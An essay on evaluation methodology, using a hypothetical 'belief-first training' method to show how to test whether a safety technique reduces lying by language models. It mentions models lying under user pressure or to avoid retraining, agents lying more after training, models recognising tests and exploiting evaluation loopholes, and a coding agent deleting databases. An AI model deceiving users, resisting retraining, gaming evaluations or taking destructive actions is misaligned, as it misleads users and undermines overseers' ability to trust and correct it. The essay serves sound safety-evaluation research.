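Mathematical guarantees do not yet cover general-purpose assistants, so a claim that a safety method works in general has to rest mostly on experiments. Take a hypothetical example. A team develops belief-first training, in which a language model writes down what it believes, then answers, and earns a reward when the two agree. On one benchmark, where a user presses the model to say something false, the share of lies falls from 45% to 18%. The team wants to announce that its method reduces deception. It could first take seven steps:

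1. State which settings and models the claim covers.
2. Check that the benchmarks measure deception.
3. Sample settings that differ in source, format and scoring.
4. Hold out whole families of settings during development.
5. Test models of different sizes from different developers.
6. Write down where the proposed explanation predicts failure, and test there.
7. Report the spread and the worst case as well as the mean.

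### What the claim covers

The team limits its claim to lies, meaning false statements that contradict what the model demonstrably believes. "Deception" would be too broad, because a model can also mislead people with true statements. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed tested a combination of several abilities or tendencies, and they recommend measuring each part separately and saying which parts a benchmark leaves out.

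It then has to list the ways situations involving lies can differ. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this, in answer to Newell's complaint that psychological findings do not build on one another. They point out that experimenters usually vary one or two things, fix the rest, and treat whatever their theory doesn't mention as irrelevant. For example, after a century of experiments on groups, some studies find that groups outperform individuals because members share information, and others find that groups do worse because members loaf or conform. The experimenters had no common way of describing how their studies differed, so later reviewers cannot work out which differences produced the conflict.

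Almaatouq and colleagues recommend an alternative, integrative experiment design. Researchers first map a design space whose dimensions describe an experiment's context, such as the task and the incentives, and the population taking part. They then sample experiments from this space, use the results to revise their theories, and sample again.

The team treats models as the population. Its map of contexts includes four reasons for lying (pressure from a user, an instruction from the company running the model, a reward for a high score, and avoiding retraining), three formats (multiple choice, conversation, and an agent with tools), three sources of questions, and two ways of scoring. Combining these gives 72 possible settings.

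### Whether the benchmarks measure lying

If several benchmarks measure lying, their scores should have something in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the latent factor model as the simplest mathematical description of this. In its basic form, a model's score on benchmark j is

xⱼ = λⱼD + eⱼ,

where D is the model's tendency to lie, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score. With all quantities on a standard scale and unrelated errors, two benchmarks with λ of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56 across models. The team can check this on existing models before using its method. If one benchmark has a correlation of 0.1 with the others and 0.6 with a test of general knowledge, it probably measures knowledge. Only 35.2% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their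 benchmark with others for a similar property.

A model may answer falsely because it doesn't know the truth, or lose points because it gets a required output format wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing knowledge and formatting skills separately and adjusting the scores to account for them.

Some test items will be broken. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a well-known test of airline customer service agents. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones, then read the transcripts and analyzed them with language models to find out why. Half of the 50 tasks had faults, such as ambiguous instructions or a reference answer that broke the airline's stated policy. On average, agents got 20.8% of all the tasks right in five out of five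 attempts, compared with 40.0% of the tasks without faults.

People may disagree about the labels too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One had worked on mental health and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He held group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer to agreement. Another thought that a benchmark should record such disagreement, because people in different places have different ideas of harm. People disagree less about what counts as a lie than about what counts as harm, but two people should still label a sample independently, and the team should publish how often they agree.

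### Choosing settings and models

Developers often build benchmarks from whatever data is easily available. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on such data and only 7.0% entirely on random samples. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same articles agreed only moderately.

Benchmarks with different names can also share material. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) reviews about 110 studies critical of benchmarks, one of which found that more than 70% of the datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. A team testing a safety result should trace where its questions come from and count benchmarks that share questions as one source.

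Many prompts written from a few templates provide less evidence than their number suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction to tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. If n prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, they are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent prompts. With ρ at 0.1, 500 prompts from 20 templates are worth about 147. Writing new templates would therefore help the team more than rewording old ones.

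The team samples two settings for each combination of reason and format, 24 in all. But it cannot sample from a dimension that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks tested only known risks and just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Open-ended testing, in which another model or outside experts try any method to make the model lie, would partly fill this gap.

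Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, in *Representative design*, dispute the claim by Almaatouq and colleagues that one-at-a-time experiments had no realistic alternative. In representative design, researchers sample situations from the environment to which they want to generalise. This suits a company that knows its customers and can sample their requests. A team making a claim about models in general has no single environment to sample from, so a map is more useful.

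Next, the team decides which settings its developers may see. They develop the method on only two reasons, pressure from users and instructions from companies, and two formats, multiple choice and conversation. That leaves eight of the 12 combinations of reason and format for the final test, each with a new reason, a new format or both. A random split of the questions would put every reason and format in both halves. If developers change the method after seeing the final results, they need new families for the next test. A method tuned on the test settings may improve little elsewhere, as happened with the jailbreak methods tuned on one benchmark.

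Someone outside the team should keep the held-out questions. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold them under controlled access, partly because models improve on public tests until the tests no longer distinguish one model from another. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed gives each of his datasets an estimated expiry date because he expects published prompts to end up in training data.

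Finally, the team chooses models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters from each of two developers. It trains each one with and without the method, three times with different random seeds. Suppose the method reduces lies by an average of 20 percentage points in the small models, 14 in the medium ones and 8 in the large ones. The overall average of 14 would overstate the benefit for the large models. If the trend continued, the reduction would be only 2 points for a model with a trillion parameters.

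### Predicting failures in advance

The team thinks its method works because the training ties a model's replies to its beliefs. At least two other explanations would also fit the original result, and the team can write down what each one predicts:

- If training ties replies to beliefs, lies in conversation should become rarer even when the model has a new reason to lie. Lies that an agent writes into files should hardly change, because the training rewarded only replies.
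- If the model has become more evasive, it should also give fewer direct answers to harmless questions.
- If the model has learned to recognise prompts like those in training, the improvement should disappear when the reason for lying is new.

Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to the results. The same document should also list the predicted failures. Otherwise, the team could dismiss poor results for agents by claiming it had always expected them.

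### Spread and worst case

The table gives invented results for the full test. Each number is the percentage-point reduction in lies, averaged over the six models. The team used the first two rows of the multiple-choice and conversation columns for development.

| Reason for lying | Multiple choice | Conversation | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a user | 27 | 25 | 15 |
| Instruction from a company | 26 | 22 | 12 |
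| Reward for a high score | 24 | 22 | 6 |
| Avoiding retraining | 19 | 18 | −4 |

The mean improvement is 25 points on the four development families and 14 on the eight held-out ones. The held-out results have a standard deviation of about 9, which gives a 95% prediction interval of about −9 to 37 for another family like them. In the held-out family with the worst result, agents that could avoid retraining lied more often after the training. The lowest of eight results is usually partly bad luck, so the team should repeat that test before concluding that its method does harm.

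The improvement carried over to conversations that gave the model new reasons to lie, which is evidence against the model having only learned to recognise familiar prompts. If the model also answers harmless questions as directly as before, evasiveness is unlikely to explain the improvement either. The team's explanation roughly predicted the weak results for agents, but the reductions of 15 and 12 points are larger than it implied. The team should therefore count lies in agents' replies separately from lies in files. If lies in files also became rarer, the method would work more widely than the team expected, and the team's explanation would be wrong.

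A percentage of lies also doesn't show how serious they are. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks used pass or fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. A model that stops flattering users about their poems but still hides failed backups could score well on a count of lies. The team should report serious lies separately, even though there will be fewer of them.

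### Rare lies

Serious lies may be so rare that the test finds none. If a model tells them at a rate of p per prompt, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with rare catastrophes. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the lying rate. For 520 prompts without a lie, the limit is 0.57%, about one in 174. According to Kaur, a test needs the following number of prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing the lies altogether:

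| True rate of lying | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Showing that a method reduces rare lies is harder, because the team has to compare two rates. The team needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. About 60 per version would be enough for a fall from 40% to 20%.

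Kaur also calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's lying rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both seem equally likely. After 520 prompts without a lie, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 43%. A test that is informative when lies are common can therefore be nearly useless when they are rare.

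More skilful testing can help where more prompts cannot. Suppose an expert runs a campaign to make a model lie, adapting each attempt to the last, and such campaigns succeed against 90% of models with a dangerous tendency to lie and 10% of acceptable ones. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert uses. If a model had an even chance of being dangerous, one failed campaign would reduce that chance to 10%. Kaur estimates that a tester would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get as much evidence about whether a model lies at a rate of 0.1% or 0.05%.

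The 90% has to come from campaigns against models known to lie, such as those researchers have deliberately trained to lie. The team also needs the 10%, because a campaign that succeeds equally often against dangerous and acceptable models cannot distinguish between them. Kaur's mathematics is elementary and mostly decades old, and the success rates are illustrative. The calculations also assume independent trials, and if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, success rates against known liars no longer predict success rates against the new model.

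### From tests to real use

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Even the held-out families cannot rule this out for belief-first training, because they are also tests.

Real requests also differ from test prompts. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real queries. This difference is partly by design, since the benchmarks imitate attacks and most users are not attackers. But it means that a good result on these benchmarks is weak evidence about how a model handles ordinary requests.

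The software around a model can matter too. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's website with the programming interface researchers normally test through. They put 401 questions about social bias and safety to both, with and without web search, three times each. On the safety questions, the programming interface was right 88.5% of the time without search and the website 85.9%. With search, the figures were 80.6% and 84.4%. In the least consistent condition, the answers to about 21% of the questions changed between runs. These differences are modest, they come from multiple-choice questions put to one company's product, and they don't show how lying would change. A team studying lying could find out at little cost by rerunning a few hundred of its prompts through the finished product.

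Transcripts can reveal problems that scores miss. In the airline test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but Kirgis and colleagues found that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often. A model that plans to lie and then answers honestly would also get full marks from a scorer that reads only the answer. Critics object that using language models to read transcripts is expensive and introduces new errors. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one specified behaviour in a transcript is easier than performing the task, and that people can check a sample of the labels. They also consider reading transcripts cheaper than running more tests, because the language model reads each one only a few times.

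The harm a model does also depends on how often people put it in a risky situation, so a 20-point reduction matters much more in a situation that arises a million times a day than in one that arises twice a year. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm to American teenagers asking about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The calculation relies on rough assumptions about use and does not measure actual injuries.

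Companies seem to rely on evidence other than published benchmarks for deployed systems. The industry developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed instead used adversarial testing, user logs and user feedback, which they could update continually. Only one of the five developers regularly updated his published benchmark. Another had planned to but never learned whether anyone was using it. Five people recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts cannot represent the field, but companies could fix the lack of feedback by sharing what they find after release. For example, a company that adopts belief-first training could check a sample of conversations for lies each month and publish the rate.

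### Cost, and when a narrow claim is enough

The team's plan requires 36 training runs. Testing each resulting model on 500 prompts in each of the 24 settings produces 432,000 answers, which someone has to score and partly check by hand. A large company could afford this, but many academic groups could not. The team could save money by testing the small models first and stopping if the method fails on the first few held-out families. Bean and colleagues also note that a small, well-sampled dataset can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run. The team should cut the number of prompts per setting before the number of settings, since extra prompts don't reduce the differences between settings.

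Many decisions don't need a general claim. A company that runs one chatbot needs to know whether the method works on its own model and for its customers, and it can test that directly. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a model sometimes does something dangerous. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases, where people can easily check each suspected deletion, so the search should focus on not missing any. For very rare harms, a narrow claim may be the only one developers can honestly make. Kaur suggests that they say when no feasible number of prompts could establish safety, and name the other evidence they rely on.

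Broad claims matter more when other people will act on them without running their own tests. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A regulator who reads that a method "reduces deception" may assume the claim covers agents.

The team's results support a narrower claim. In models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, belief-first training reduced lying in multiple-choice answers and conversation by 18 to 24 points across four held-out families. The effect was smaller in larger models, and the method did not reliably reduce lying by agents. A company with a medium-sized chatbot could reasonably try the method on that evidence, but a laboratory training a much larger agent would have to test it again.
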